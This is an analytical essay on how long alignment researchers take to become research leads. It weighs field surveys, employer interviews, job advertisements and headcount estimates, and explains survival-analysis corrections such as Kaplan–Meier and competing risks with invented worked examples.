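About 75 percent of respondents had done alignment research for more than a year, and about 40 percent had been involved for at least two years. These figures don't show whether most people leave within two years, because a fast-growing field would also have many newcomers. If the sample was representative, the 40 percent figure could mean that nobody had left in the previous two years and the field had grown to two and a half times its earlier size, or that the field hadn't grown and 60 percent of those present two years earlier had left.

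AE Studio published the anonymised answers along with a tool for filtering them, so anyone can check how long the 22 or so leaders had been in the field. For most of them, this would overstate how long they took to become leaders, because it would include the years they had already spent leading. It would be more informative for the newest leaders, since anyone running an organisation after less than a year in the field must have reached that position in less than a year. There may be only a handful of such people, and the survey can't show how many others tried to do the same and gave up.

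How well the 125 represent the field is disputed. One critic expected them to be mostly junior people who were less involved in the field and placed a lower value on their time. AE Studio replied that about 80 percent had funding for their work, and listed organisations where respondents worked, including OpenAI, Anthropic and METR. But the list contains only 24 distinct organisations (AI Safety Camp appears under both its full name and its initials), so 24 respondents could have produced it. It also doesn't show how senior those respondents were.

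The critic's concern about time is plausible too. AE Studio expected the form to take 10 to 15 minutes, but one respondent timed it at 30, including the optional questions. A $40 donation may be a good reason for a newcomer to spend half an hour on a form, but someone with a team to supervise and a paper due is more likely to skip it.

AE Studio also surveyed about 250 people in effective altruism, again mostly through forum posts. They considered global health and animal welfare more promising than work on AI risk. In the comments on *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, a researcher who works on the EA Survey objected that that survey's much larger samples showed a different pattern. Among more than 500 respondents employed at effective altruism organisations, AI risk and biosecurity were the highest priorities.

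AE Studio pointed out that its survey asked how promising each cause was, while the EA Survey asked how highly people would prioritise it. This could explain some of the difference in results. But the EA Survey also found that priorities varied with how involved people were, so a survey that attracts a different mix of people can easily get a different answer. Results about experience are probably even more sensitive to that mix, because the most involved people tend to be those who have stayed longest.

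### Surveys of senior people

Other surveys cover senior people and so are better suited to studying leadership, but they were designed to answer other questions. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, surveyed 25 attendees of the 2024 Meta Coordination Forum about funding, the most valuable skills and the value of different kinds of hire. It also sent a shorter version to other organisations connected with effective altruism, but only seven responded.

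Justen, Base and Li, who worked at the Centre for Effective Altruism, received answers from 19 AI safety experts. They warn that the results reflect the views of experts well known to the centre's experienced staff, rather than those of everyone in AI safety. Eleven respondents worked on governance and strategy and eleven on technical safety, so some did both.

Asking such people one more question, such as "In what year did you first direct somebody else's research?", would have produced a date for nearly every lead in the sample. The dates would have come only from people who had succeeded, but most field surveys provide less than that.

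Some studies use experience to select participants. The interviewer for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) chose people partly for their seniority and partly because they were easy to track down. Participants in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) could qualify with at least a year of postgraduate experience in a machine learning role. These selection criteria are not evidence that AI safety researchers are mostly senior or that newcomers need a year of experience to become experts.

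### MATS's interviews with employers

Employers see many people's careers, including those of applicants they turned down. The 23 interviews MATS conducted in late 2025 are the most detailed account of what employers look for.

John Teichman conducted all the interviews and wrote the report. MATS chose the organisations using its own knowledge of the field. They included funders, think tanks, AI companies, nonprofits, for-profit safety organisations and government bodies. The interviewees were typically team leads, programme leads, founders or hiring managers. Fewer of them worked on governance than on technical research, so the findings are more reliable for technical research.

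Interviewees said that a senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before the quality of the mentoring falls. Organisations with too few senior researchers avoid hiring anyone who needs much help, even when they have the money. They look instead for experienced researchers who can set an agenda and work without close supervision from the start. This keeps out many juniors who could have become supervisors a few years later, which helps prolong the shortage of supervisors.

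Some larger organisations did have enough senior people to take on more staff, but internal headcount limits prevented them from hiring.

Employers put the most trust in direct experience of working with a candidate, then in a strong recommendation from a colleague whose judgement they knew. Both counted for more than credentials, interviews or even publications. One reason was that nearly every professor describes their students as brilliant, so ordinary academic references are of little use. MATS gives no minimum number of years for a research lead, which makes sense if employers decide mainly by watching people work.

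The complaint that three-month fellowships are often too short is also about how long employers need to observe someone, since three months may not be enough to see whether the research questions a fellow chose turn out well. Fellows don't necessarily need more than three months to become independent. Someone who arrives with ten years of research experience may be independent on the first day and still need six months to convince an employer.

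If time to lead is measured up to a job or promotion, it includes the time other people took to recognise the person's ability. Better references could shorten that delay without anyone learning faster. Interviewees suggested that mentors write a standard evaluation of each fellow, covering research taste, speed, communication and independence. Some also wanted four-week work trials, which would let them screen four to five times as many people. A trial of that length is probably long enough to show whether someone works well with a particular team, but too short to show whether they should lead one.

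Much of the experience AI companies want comes from outside alignment. The people who build safety measures into products need senior software engineering skills, which usually take years in industry to develop. Companies fill most of these posts with engineers they already employ. If an engineer moves to a safety team and soon leads it, counting their experience only from the move would leave out most of their preparation.

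MATS has an interest in some of these findings, because it runs a fellowship and reports that fellowships are an important source of recruits. But it also published the complaint that fellowships like its own are often too short, which makes the report more credible. When a reader asked how well its 2024 predictions about employers' needs had held up, the reply was that MATS hadn't formally checked but they seemed right in direction. That is a reason to trust the interviews more on what employers wanted in 2025 than on what they will want in 2028.

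### One to three years, but not for research

In 2025, 80,000 Hours surveyed 38 people who were running AI safety organisations. Conor Barnes and Benjamin Todd asked them whom their organisations planned to hire in the coming years, how people could prepare for a job, and which qualities were hardest to find. *Survey results* (80,000 Hours, 2025) describes the respondents as top figures in AI safety, while *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025), which presents the same results, calls them hiring managers in its title.

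Several respondents said that someone who is talented, or has one to three years' experience in a relevant skill, may need only a BlueDot course or a fellowship to learn enough about AI to be hired. Barnes explicitly excludes technical research roles from this, so "one to three years" is not an estimate of how long it takes to become an alignment researcher, let alone a lead.

People may also gain the one to three years of experience before they enter AI safety. For example, an event organiser could spend three years at a start-up, take a 30-hour course and apply for an operations job the following month. For policy work, respondents similarly considered one to three years of general policy experience plenty to start having an impact, though neither figure is about leading people.

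Barnes concludes that people don't need ten or more years' experience to make a meaningful contribution. This encouraging conclusion is probably true, but he was writing a newsletter for job hunters, and he uses "several" without saying how many of the 38 people agreed with each point.

The survey and the MATS interviews also suggest different shortages. The people 80,000 Hours surveyed had trouble finding chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers and European citizens who know about AI. A few months later, MATS's interviewees emphasised research supervisors. This is probably because MATS concentrated on technical safety, while 80,000 Hours surveyed leaders of organisations working more broadly on making advanced AI go well.

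Employers may care more about ability than about years of experience. In BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*, hiring managers in technical research, policy and communications said they struggled to find people who could lead work independently. Candidates could show a strong track record through years of professional experience or "a few impressive projects". If a few good projects can replace several years of experience, employers are using those years as a sign of ability rather than as a requirement.

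### Four years in job advertisements

AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) covers 69 vacancies at eight AI safety organisations, taken directly from their hiring systems on 17 June 2026. Eleven of the vacancies stated a minimum number of years of experience, and the median minimum was four. OpenAI's advertisement for a technical safety lead also asked for at least four years, but a hiring minimum doesn't necessarily show how long it takes to become a lead.

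But the median depends on very few advertisements, because 58 had no stated minimum. Half a dozen with a minimum of at least four years would be enough to produce it. AIS Hiring Snapshot warns that the sample is small and that employers reuse templates. If one organisation pasted the same sentence into five advertisements, its policy would count five times.

The 69 vacancies also included many jobs outside research. About 46 percent had explicitly senior titles, including Chief of Staff and Director, whose holders may never choose a research question. Only 6 percent, or about four vacancies, were clearly open to people early in their careers, because the title included a word such as "intern" or "fellow" or the employer asked for no more than two years' experience. Some of the other 94 percent may also have been open to them, since many titles gave no indication of seniority.

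The snapshot's median minimum of four years doesn't necessarily contradict the people who told 80,000 Hours that one to three years could be enough for a good candidate outside technical research. The median comes from the few employers who chose to state a minimum, and those with lower or more flexible standards may not give a number.

Employers use experience requirements to decide which applications to reject. The requirements don't measure how long people take to learn the job, just as the minimum age for a driving licence doesn't measure how long people take to learn to drive.

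A lab might advertise for a team lead with at least four years' experience and hire someone who has worked in software for six years and AI safety for three, but has never led research. In the same month, it might promote one of its own researchers, who joined as a beginner two years earlier, to lead another team. The two people would have become leads three years and two years after starting their first safety jobs, but someone reading the advertisement would see only the four-year requirement.

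Employers rarely advertise promotions like the second one or jobs that go to someone they already know. AIS Hiring Snapshot points out that much senior hiring happens this way. MATS's interviewees rely heavily on people they have worked with, so advertisements may miss the appointments that matter most for measuring time to lead.

Experience requirements also change with the supply of candidates. An employer with 300 good applicants can ask for six years of experience just to shorten the list, while one that urgently needs a supervisor may accept two. If the number of applicants doubled next year, the median requirement could rise even if people learned the work as quickly as before.

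Requirements are still some evidence of how much experience a job takes. An employer who asks for four years presumably thinks a five-week bootcamp isn't enough, and employers have usually seen more people succeed and fail in a job than a career adviser has. Requirements can also affect how quickly people advance. If most employers refused to consider anyone with less than four years' experience, few people could become leads sooner by applying for a job, however good they were.

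Employers could use their own personnel records to work out how long researchers take to become leads. An organisation could list everyone who joined its research staff in 2022, find the date when each person first supervised someone, and ask their managers who was choosing the research questions at the time. It would also know who had left before leading anyone. Data from even ten organisations would be far better evidence than hundreds of job advertisements.

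## Headcounts and what they imply about experience

Organisations rarely publish personnel records, but many list their staff online, so outsiders can estimate how many people work in AI safety. They can then compare headcounts from different years to estimate the maximum number of those people who could be experienced.

Stephen McAleese has published two detailed estimates of the size of the AI safety field. *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022) put it at about 400 full-time equivalents (FTEs), with 300 in technical research and 100 in non-technical work such as governance. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) put it at about 1,100, with 600 technical and 500 non-technical.

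### How McAleese made the estimates

McAleese begins with a list of organisations. His technical list had 21 named organisations and research groups in 2022 and about 70 in 2025.

McAleese then estimates how many people at each organisation work on AI safety. In 2022, he relied most on web pages that list researchers, then on asking people who worked there, then on counting the authors of safety publications, and least on LinkedIn. For the 2025 estimate, he looked at team pages, LinkedIn and each organisation's output, and then made what he calls an intuitive guess. At the large AI companies, he looked for teams working full-time on safety or interpretability, and estimated 40 FTEs at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI.

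Each organisation also gets a founding year and a single category. All 40 of Anthropic's FTEs count as interpretability, for example, so the categories are a poor guide to what individuals work on.

McAleese adds up the organisations that were active in each year from 2010 to 2025 and fits a curve to the totals. For technical work, an exponential curve fits best, with growth of 21 percent a year in FTEs and 24 percent in organisations. For non-technical work, he fits a straight line and puts growth at roughly 30 percent a year. Linear growth means adding the same number of people every year, so the percentage growth rate falls as the field grows, and the 30 percent must be an average.

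The guesses can vary a lot even for one organisation. In 2022, the website of the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group in Berkeley, listed 40 researchers, students and interns. McAleese first put CHAI at 30, then at 25. One commenter thought that about six of them did anything recognisable as alignment research. In 2025 McAleese put it at 10, and a member of CHAI replied that 18 would be closer. Someone who compared only McAleese's figures for 2022 and 2025 would conclude that CHAI had lost more than half its researchers.

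McAleese added up the lowest and highest plausible figures for every row to get a range of 99 to 558 for the technical total in 2022. This range would be far too wide if the errors were unrelated, because high and low guesses would tend to cancel out. But a decision such as whether to count students affects many rows at once, so the errors probably don't cancel out that well.

### Corrections and objections

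Readers corrected both estimates. In 2022, McAleese removed two organisations that seemed to have no full-time researchers and cut the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence from 10 to 4. He had also counted authors on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, without noticing that some were already counted under their employers. After looking up everyone who had posted there in the previous six months or so, he replaced the forum count with a row called "Other", for people outside the listed organisations.

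In 2025, a commenter noticed that McAleese had listed Apart Research twice, once with 10 FTEs and once with 40. McAleese removed the duplicate, and his total for active technical FTEs is now 604, down from 620.

A more serious objection was that McAleese's graph overstated past headcounts. It showed about 50 people doing this kind of research in 2015, but a commenter who was around then remembered at most 30. McAleese agreed that 50 was too high. His model gives every organisation its present size from the year it was founded, so Google DeepMind has 30 safety researchers in 2010. He suggested that starting each organisation with one person and adding people steadily might be more realistic, although it would be wrong for organisations that grow quickly and then stop.

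Another commenter pointed out that McAleese now showed more than 100 technical researchers in 2016, whereas his earlier post had shown fewer than 50. The commenter argued that if McAleese kept discovering people who had been in the field for years, his latest total was probably too low by a factor of 1.5 to 2. McAleese replied that he had added organisations but had also changed the model. The earlier model had assumed steady growth from the founding date. This answers part of the objection, because the change of model alone would have raised the 2016 figures.

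### Who is missing from the lists

The CHAI member's main complaint was that McAleese had counted people at AI safety organisations rather than people working on AI safety. Many academics do relevant research in departments that don't use the "AI safety" label, and several Chinese groups were missing. McAleese accepted the first point and said that a language model researcher who split their time between safety and other work wouldn't appear in his count.

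Safety staff at large companies are also hard to find. A commenter thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, compared with the 30 on the list. McAleese said he could be underestimating headcounts at companies that had grown quickly, and that many employees might work on safety some of the time.

McAleese's 2022 estimate included independent researchers, but the 2025 estimate omits almost all of them. The "Other" row in the 2022 table had 80 people, including independent researchers, graduate students and participants in programmes such as MATS. That was 29 percent of the unrounded technical total of 277. The 2025 table has no such row, and only two of its entries are for individual named researchers. This omission could be large, since 29 percent of respondents to MATS's 2024 survey were doing alignment research independently.

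Because some researchers work part-time, a limit on the number of experienced FTEs isn't a limit on the number of experienced people. Twenty people who each work half the week count as 10 FTEs but have 20 careers.

The lists also include some people who probably don't do research. The 604 technical FTEs include 20 at MATS and 10 at the London Initiative for AI Safety and related programmes, some of whom presumably run training for others.

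The non-technical estimates are even less comparable. In 2022, McAleese counted researchers at 12 organisations, plus a few others. By 2025 he had added campaign groups and government bodies, including 50 FTEs at the European AI Office. He also added the Ada Lovelace Institute, the AI Now Institute and The Future Society, which together have 48 FTEs and all existed well before 2022. His count for the Leverhulme Centre rose from 4 to 25, but someone who works there guessed that only about a quarter of the 25, or about six, were relevant. Growth from 100 to 500 would be 71 percent a year, but much of it comes from a broader definition.

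### Other estimates

Most other estimates differ mainly in whom they count.

| Estimate | Who counts | Result |
|---|---|---:|
| Vox, 2020 | Full-time technical safety researchers | about 50 |
| Benjamin Todd, 2022 | Technical researchers in about 10 groups | about 100 |
| 80,000 Hours, 2022 | People reducing catastrophic risks from AI | about 300, later 400 |
| McAleese, 2022 | FTEs at listed organisations, plus independents and trainees | about 400 |
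| McAleese, 2025 | FTEs at listed organisations | about 1,100 |
| Glass.ai, 2026 | Safety staff at four AI companies | 373 |
| 80,000 Hours, current | People working on major AI risks | a few thousand |

80,000 Hours raised its 2022 estimate from 300 to 400 that December, and explained that the change reflected a better estimate rather than many people joining. The new estimate combined three methods, which gave averages of 196, 267 and 580 for technical work. The method that gave 580 included relevant academic work, so counting academics could easily double the total. The method that gave 267 used McAleese's figures, so the two estimates of 400 are not independent.

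80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* says McAleese's count of 1,100 may be too low because it covers only organisations that describe their work as AI safety. 80,000 Hours' own estimate is a few thousand people, including some who work on risks other than AI systems seeking power. Its *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* gives the same rough figure for people focused on the most important challenges from AI. "A few thousand" is too vague for calculating a growth rate, and its difference from the 2022 figure of 300 would mostly reflect the change in definition.

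The most recent count covers only companies. It appears in Olson's column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (2026), which Mint later republished as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* The business intelligence firm Glass.ai searched LinkedIn, company websites and news articles for the column, looking for safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. It found 373, about 3 percent of the more than 11,000 employees at the four companies. Anthropic had 119, roughly three times McAleese's figure from the previous year.

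Hiring may explain some of that difference, but Glass.ai also used a much broader definition. Mint reports that it counted people who work on security or on protecting users' mental health, fellows on temporary contracts, and participants in bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding flaws. The three companies that responded still called the figures too low, though none provided a better one. Anthropic said that safety work was part of all its key teams. This may be true, but a company accused of neglecting safety has a reason to define safety work broadly.

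### From headcounts to years of experience

If there were 300 technical FTEs in 2022 and 600 in 2025, at most half of the 2025 workforce had been in the field for three years. This assumes that both counts cover the same kinds of worker and that nobody who had left the field came back.

The same reasoning works for any number of years if growth is steady. Suppose a field has 100 people today and has grown by 21 percent a year. A year ago it had 100 ÷ 1.21 ≈ 83 people. If nobody has left, all 83 are still there, so 83 percent of the field has at least one year of experience. For growth *g* and *T* years, the share with at least *T* years is

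(1 + g)^−T.

At 21 percent growth, 1.21⁻⁵ ≈ 0.39, so 39 percent of the field has five years or more.

People who leave lower this share, because newcomers have to replace them as well as provide the growth. If a fraction *x* of the workforce leaves each year, whatever their experience, the share with at least *T* years becomes

((1 − x) ÷ (1 + g))^T.

| Growth per year | Leave each year | At least 3 years | At least 5 years | At least 8 years |
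|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 21% | none | 56% | 39% | 22% |
| 21% | 10% | 41% | 23% | 9% |
| 21% | 20% | 29% | 13% | 4% |
| 26% | none | 50% | 31% | 16% |
| 26% | 10% | 36% | 19% | 7% |

If most of the people who leave are newcomers, experienced people make up a larger share than the second formula gives, because someone who leaves alignment research after six months has little effect on how many people have five years' experience.

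The formula offers a rough check on AE Studio's survey of alignment researchers, in which about 40 percent had been involved for at least two years. If the field grew 21 percent a year and nobody left, that share would be 68 percent. For the share to be 40 percent, nearly a quarter of the field would have to leave every year. That is possible, but the survey may have overrepresented newcomers, or the field may have been growing faster than 21 percent a year.

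The assumption of steady growth also matters over five years. At 21 percent a year, 604 FTEs in 2025 imply about 233 in 2020, so at most 39 percent could have five years' experience. But the groups in McAleese's 2025 table founded by 2020 add up to only 154 FTEs, even though the model counts them at their present size from the start. That would lower the maximum to about 25 percent. If Vox was right that only about 50 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2020, the maximum would be 8 percent. McAleese describes slow growth until 2020 and rapid growth afterwards, so 39 percent is probably too high.

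These differences matter for supervision. If 39 percent of researchers have five years' experience, there are fewer than two newer colleagues for each of them, but if only 8 percent do, there are more than eleven.

The limit could instead be too low if the earlier count missed experienced people. About 20 of the groups in the 2025 table, with 143 FTEs between them, existed by 2022 but had no row in that year's technical table. One is the Stanford Center for AI Safety, which dates from 2018. If 100 of these people were already doing safety research in 2022 and McAleese didn't count them under "Other", the true total for 2022 would be 400 rather than 300, and up to two-thirds of the 600 could have had three years' experience.

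The limit applies only to experience within AI safety. A machine learning professor who moved into the field in 2024 has one year of AI safety experience in 2025, even if they had led research for perhaps fifteen years before that.

### Why doubling in three years doesn't match 21 percent

A field that doubles in three years grows by 26 percent a year (1.26³ ≈ 2). The unrounded figures, 277 and 604, give 30 percent. McAleese's curve gives 21 percent because it covers 2010 to 2025 and uses a different figure for 2022.

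In the appendix to his 2025 post, McAleese compares the old and new versions. The old curve grew by 28 percent a year and predicted 484 technical FTEs in 2025, about 20 percent below his new count. In the new version, the extra organisations and the constant staff numbers both raise the counts for earlier years, so growth to the same present count looks slower.

The second change has a large effect on the figures for Anthropic. In 2022, McAleese estimated that it had 15 safety researchers. The new version lists 40 for every year since 2021, so it no longer shows the growth from 15 to 40. An analyst estimating experience from the new figures would count the additional 25 people as having been at Anthropic since 2021, when many of them may have arrived in 2024.

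The groups in the new table that were founded by 2022 add up to 386 FTEs. If the field grew from 386 to 604 in three years, it grew 16 percent a year, and up to 64 percent of the 2025 workforce could have three years' experience. Starting from 277 lowers that maximum to 46 percent. The 64 percent figure assumes constant staff numbers, which McAleese admits is unrealistic, and the 46 percent figure relies on a first count that missed existing groups. "At most about half" is a reasonable but rough summary.

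### What headcounts can say about research leads

Headcounts can rule out some claims about how much experience research leads have. If every lead needed at least five years in AI safety, there couldn't be more leads in 2025 than there were people in the field in 2020. Yet about 60 of the active groups in McAleese's 2025 table have two or more FTEs, and most of them presumably have someone who chooses the questions and directs others. Large companies must have several such people. If Vox's figure of about 50 people in 2020 was roughly right, some of these leads had less than five years in the field.

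This doesn't mean that beginners can learn to lead quickly. About a dozen of the groups are university labs, whose professors may have led other research before they turned to AI safety. Vox may also have missed people, just as McAleese did.

Headcounts cannot show when anyone began to lead. Two hypothetical fields could each reach 600 people after growing by 21 percent a year, with no departures. If everyone becomes a lead after two years in the first field and after six in the second, the first has about 410 leads and the second about 190. Their headcounts and amounts of experience are the same every year, although people in the second field wait three times as long to lead. Even a perfect count of leads would distinguish the fields only because everyone within each one takes the same time. In a real field, some people lead after two years, some after eight and many never do, so an analyst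 needs dates for individuals and must also allow for growth, which makes the times that current leads took look too short.

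## Estimating the time from entry to leadership

In a growing field, surveying current research leads, who are the easiest people to ask, underestimates the average time it takes to become one. Most people in the field entered recently, and only the fastest of them can already be leads.

Asking only people who became leads this year doesn't solve the problem. Suppose that half of all entrants need two years to become leads and half need eight, so the true average is five. If the intake grows by 21 percent a year, McAleese's estimate for technical research, the intake of two years ago was 1.21⁶ ≈ 3.1 times as large as the intake of eight years ago. This year's new leads therefore include 3.1 quick people for every slow one, and their average is

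(3.1 × 2 + 1 × 8) ÷ 4.1 ≈ 3.5 years.

Estimates of the time from entry to leadership based on this year's new leads would be correct if intake were constant and too long if the field were shrinking.

Epidemiologists have the same problem when they estimate how long symptoms take to appear early in an epidemic. Someone infected last week is in the data only if their symptoms came quickly. *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* (Charniga, Park and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate from early 2020 that put the average for COVID-19 at 3.49 days before correction and 4.69 days after it. The uncorrected estimate implied that a 10-day quarantine would cover 99 percent of cases, when 14 days were needed. The paper also reports that in a fast-growing epidemic with relatively long delays, the uncorrected average can be up to 50 percent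 too low. Alignment research could easily be such a case, because the field has roughly doubled in three years, and if Gleave is right that becoming a lead takes around five, the delay is longer than the doubling time.

If growth is steady, an analyst can correct for it by giving more weight to slow careers. Of 100 new leads in the example, about 76 took two years and 24 took eight. Multiplying each group by the growth since it entered gives 76 × 1.21² ≈ 111 and 24 × 1.21⁸ ≈ 110, which restores the equal split and an average of five years. But the analyst has to know the growth rate. Using 16 percent instead of 21 would give an average of 4.6 years, and using 30 percent would give 5.6. Charniga and colleagues recommend following people forward from entry where possible.

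### The Kaplan–Meier estimator

An analyst who follows people from entry onward needs a way to include those who haven't become leads yet. Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published the standard method in 1958. Medical researchers often use it to estimate how long patients survive when some are still alive at the end of a study.

The analyst goes through each time at which somebody became a lead and counts the people still at risk, meaning those who were still under observation and hadn't become leads before then. If *n* people are at risk and *d* of them become leads, the share who don't is 1 − *d*/*n*. Multiplying these shares together gives the Kaplan–Meier estimate of the proportion of entrants who are still not leads by time *t*:

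S(t) = product of (1 − dᵢ ÷ nᵢ) over all event times tᵢ up to t.

In an invented example, cohorts of 10, 20 and 40 people entered the field six, four and two years ago, and nobody has left. In each cohort, 10 percent of people become leads at year 2, another 20 percent at year 4 and another 20 percent at year 6, if the cohort has reached that year.

| People in cohort | Observed for | New leads at year 2 | New leads at year 4 | New leads at year 6 | Not yet leads |
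|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 6 years | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 20 | 4 years | 2 | 4 | not yet observed | 14 |
| 40 | 2 years | 4 | not yet observed | not yet observed | 36 |
| **70** | | **7** | **6** | **2** | **55** |

The Kaplan–Meier estimator avoids two errors. One is to estimate the time to leadership from only the 15 leads, who took 3.3 years on average, with a median of 4. The other is to look at all 70 people and conclude that only 21 percent of entrants ever become leads.

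| Year | At risk | Became leads | Share of those at risk who didn't | Estimated share of entrants not yet leads |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 70 | 7 | 63/70 = 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 27 | 6 | 21/27 ≈ 0.78 | 0.90 × 21/27 = 0.70 |
| 6 | 7 | 2 | 5/7 ≈ 0.71 | 0.70 × 5/7 = 0.50 |

The estimated median time from entry to leadership is six years for all entrants, including those who have not yet become leads, compared with four years for people who are already leads.

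The number at risk falls quickly because recent entrants drop out of the calculation when their observation ends. After year 2, 63 people aren't yet leads, but 36 of them belong to the youngest cohort, which has been observed for only two years. That leaves 27 at risk at year 4. By convention, events are counted before censoring that occurs at the same time, so all 40 people in the youngest cohort are at risk at year 2 even though their observation ends then.

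Only seven people contribute to the last step. If three of them had become leads at year 6 instead of two, the estimated share of entrants who lead by then would be 60 percent rather than 50. Greenwood's formula, the usual way to calculate the uncertainty, gives a 95 percent range of roughly 24 to 76 percent around the 50 percent estimate. A published estimate should therefore state how many people were at risk at each point. Even a perfect dataset on MATS alumni couldn't yet extend to a sixth year, and the curve near year five would depend entirely on the small first intake.

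The estimator also assumes that recent entrants will progress like earlier ones. In the example, it uses the oldest cohort's year 6 result to estimate what the result will be for the other 60 people. This assumption could be wrong in alignment research, where programmes have added mentors and AI systems are changing the work. An analyst can partly check it by calculating a separate curve for each cohort. If 20 percent of the youngest cohort had become leads by year 2, twice the share in the older cohorts, it would be unwise to assume similar results at year 6.

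People who enter the data late need different treatment. An analyst might want to time careers from a first reading course but have only the roster of a later fellowship. That roster leaves out people who gave up after the course, so the analyst should count each fellow as at risk only from the first day of the fellowship. Someone who took the course two years before the fellowship would enter the calculation at year 2.

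### When only the leads are known

Sometimes the analyst has no roster, only a list of current leads and the dates they entered. Statisticians call such data right-truncated, because the sample contains only people who have already become leads. The data in the Kaplan–Meier example also included contributors, whose records were right-censored.

Seaman, Presanis and Jackson (2021), in *Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic*, review ways to correct for this. One is to run the Kaplan–Meier calculation backwards, starting with the longest time anyone could have taken. For the 15 invented leads, it works as follows:

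1. Only the oldest cohort could have produced leads who took six years. Two of its five leads did, so 60 percent of people who lead within six years do so by year 4.
2. The two older cohorts could both have produced leads who took four years. Nine of their leads took four years or less, and six of these took exactly four. The other three are a third of the nine, so a third of people who lead by year 4 do so by year 2.
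3. A third of 60 percent is 20 percent. Of those who lead within six years, 20 percent therefore take two years, 40 percent take four and 40 percent take six.

The corrected average is 4.4 years, compared with 3.3 in the simple survey. It matches the true average in this example for people who become leaders within six years.

But this method can't show how many entrants never lead. The same 15 leads could have come from cohorts of 10, 20 and 40 people, or from cohorts ten times as large, in which the other 685 of 700 entrants were still waiting or had given up. As Seaman and colleagues explain, the share of people who experience the event within the observed period could in theory be anything from 0 to 1. A list of leads can therefore be good evidence of how fast successful people progressed, but it can't be used to estimate a newcomer's chance of becoming a lead.

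Fitting a smooth curve to the list doesn't solve this problem. The curve estimates how many people take longer than six years, but the analyst can check the curve only against careers of six years or less. Seaman and colleagues warn that a good fit over that range can be misleading, because a separate group of people may take far longer.

### Leaving the field as a competing outcome

Suppose the five people in the oldest cohort who aren't leads have left alignment research, and a directory of the field deletes anyone who leaves. The directory then lists only the cohort's five leads. A visitor could conclude that everyone who started six years ago now leads research, when only half do.

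The Kaplan–Meier estimator corrects for unfinished careers only if the people who have them are in the data. Without the five leavers, the estimated shares of people who aren't leads become 0.89 at year 2, 0.65 at year 4 and zero at year 6.

Even with a full list, an analyst has to decide how to treat people who leave. Censoring them, which means treating them as if observation had ended, would overstate how many people become leads. The same error can occur in studies of how many hip replacement patients will need a second operation, because some patients die first. *Statistical analysis of arthroplasty data* explains that censoring those patients overestimates the risk of another operation, because the Kaplan–Meier method treats them as if they could still have one. Death is a competing outcome, an event that prevents the event of interest from happening.

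Leaving the field has a similar effect in alignment research. In another invented example, an analyst follows 100 entrants for six years without losing contact with any of them.

| Time | What happens | Contributors remaining |
|---|---|---:|
| Start | 100 people enter | 100 |
| Year 1 | 40 leave the field | 60 |
| Year 3 | 20 become leads | 40 |
| Year 5 | 20 leave the field | 20 |
| Year 6 | 10 become leads | 10 |

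Thirty of the 100 people have become leads. But if the analyst treats the 60 leavers as censored, the estimated share who aren't leads by year 6 is (1 − 20/60) × (1 − 10/20) ≈ 0.33, which implies that 67 percent of entrants have become leads by then, more than twice the true 30 percent.

To get the right answer, the analyst calculates the cumulative incidence of leadership. At each event time, this method multiplies the share of all entrants who are still contributors by the share of those contributors who then become leads, and adds up the results:

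0.60 × 20/60 + 0.20 × 10/20 = 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.30.

When the analyst has followed everyone for the whole period, counting the leads gives the same result. The calculation is useful when some people entered too recently to have complete records.

The 67 percent applies only in what *Modelling competing risks in nephrology research* describes as an ideal world where the competing events don't exist. It estimates the share who would lead if nobody could leave and the leavers would have done as well as those who stayed. The second condition is doubtful, because many people presumably leave when their research is going badly or they can't find a job. The 30 percent is the better estimate for a newcomer who doesn't know whether they will stay. Someone determined to stay may have a better chance than that, but determination alone may not raise it to 67 percent.

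Cumulative incidence also changes which summary makes sense. The median time to lead is undefined for these 100 people because fewer than half have become leads. "Thirty percent led within six years" is clear and accurate, while the four-year average for the 30 who became leads leaves out the 70 who haven't.

People who leave alignment, unlike hip patients who die, can still become leads later. A researcher might spend two years at a bank and then come back to lead a team, so programmes should keep contacting people who leave. People who stop replying are a separate case, because they may already be leading teams. An analyst can censor them at the date of their last reply, then recalculate the result twice, first assuming that all of them became leads and then that none did.

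### First major grants in medical research

Medical research, unlike alignment, has an official record of when scientists first win a major grant of their own. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) tracks the first R01, its standard research grant, or one of several equivalents. NIH's *Age at First R01-Equivalent Award Remains Stable Since FY21* (2026) counts principal investigators who had not previously won a substantial independent research award from NIH. In the 2025 fiscal year there were 1,735, with a median age of 42. The median was 41 for people with PhDs and 43 for physicians. NIH treats age at first award as one of several indicators of the transition to independence.

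The median has been 42 or 43 every year since 2021, but independence has become harder to reach because grants are much scarcer. According to NIH (2026), the success rate for R01-equivalent applications fell from 21.6 percent in 2023 to 13.0 percent in 2025. Over the same two years, the number of first-time recipients fell by 30 percent, from 2,465 to 1,735. NIH attributes part of that decline to its decision to pay for more grants in full at the start, which leaves less money for other applicants.

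The median age counts only people who won a grant, which is why it didn't rise. A 42-year-old who would have won a grant in 2023 but was turned down in 2025 doesn't appear in the 2025 figure. If she wins one at 45, she will appear in the 2028 figure, and if she gives up, she will never appear. Similarly, if organisations promoted far fewer people to alignment lead next year, those they did promote could be as young as before.

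NIH also publishes application numbers and success rates for "early stage investigators", who are within ten years of their final degree or clinical training and haven't yet won a substantial NIH grant. NIH (2026) reports that 5,325 of them applied in 2023 and 29.8 percent succeeded. In 2025, 6,065 applied and 18.9 percent succeeded. Applicants and recipients both had a median age of 40 in 2025, so the recipients' ages alone would not have shown this change.

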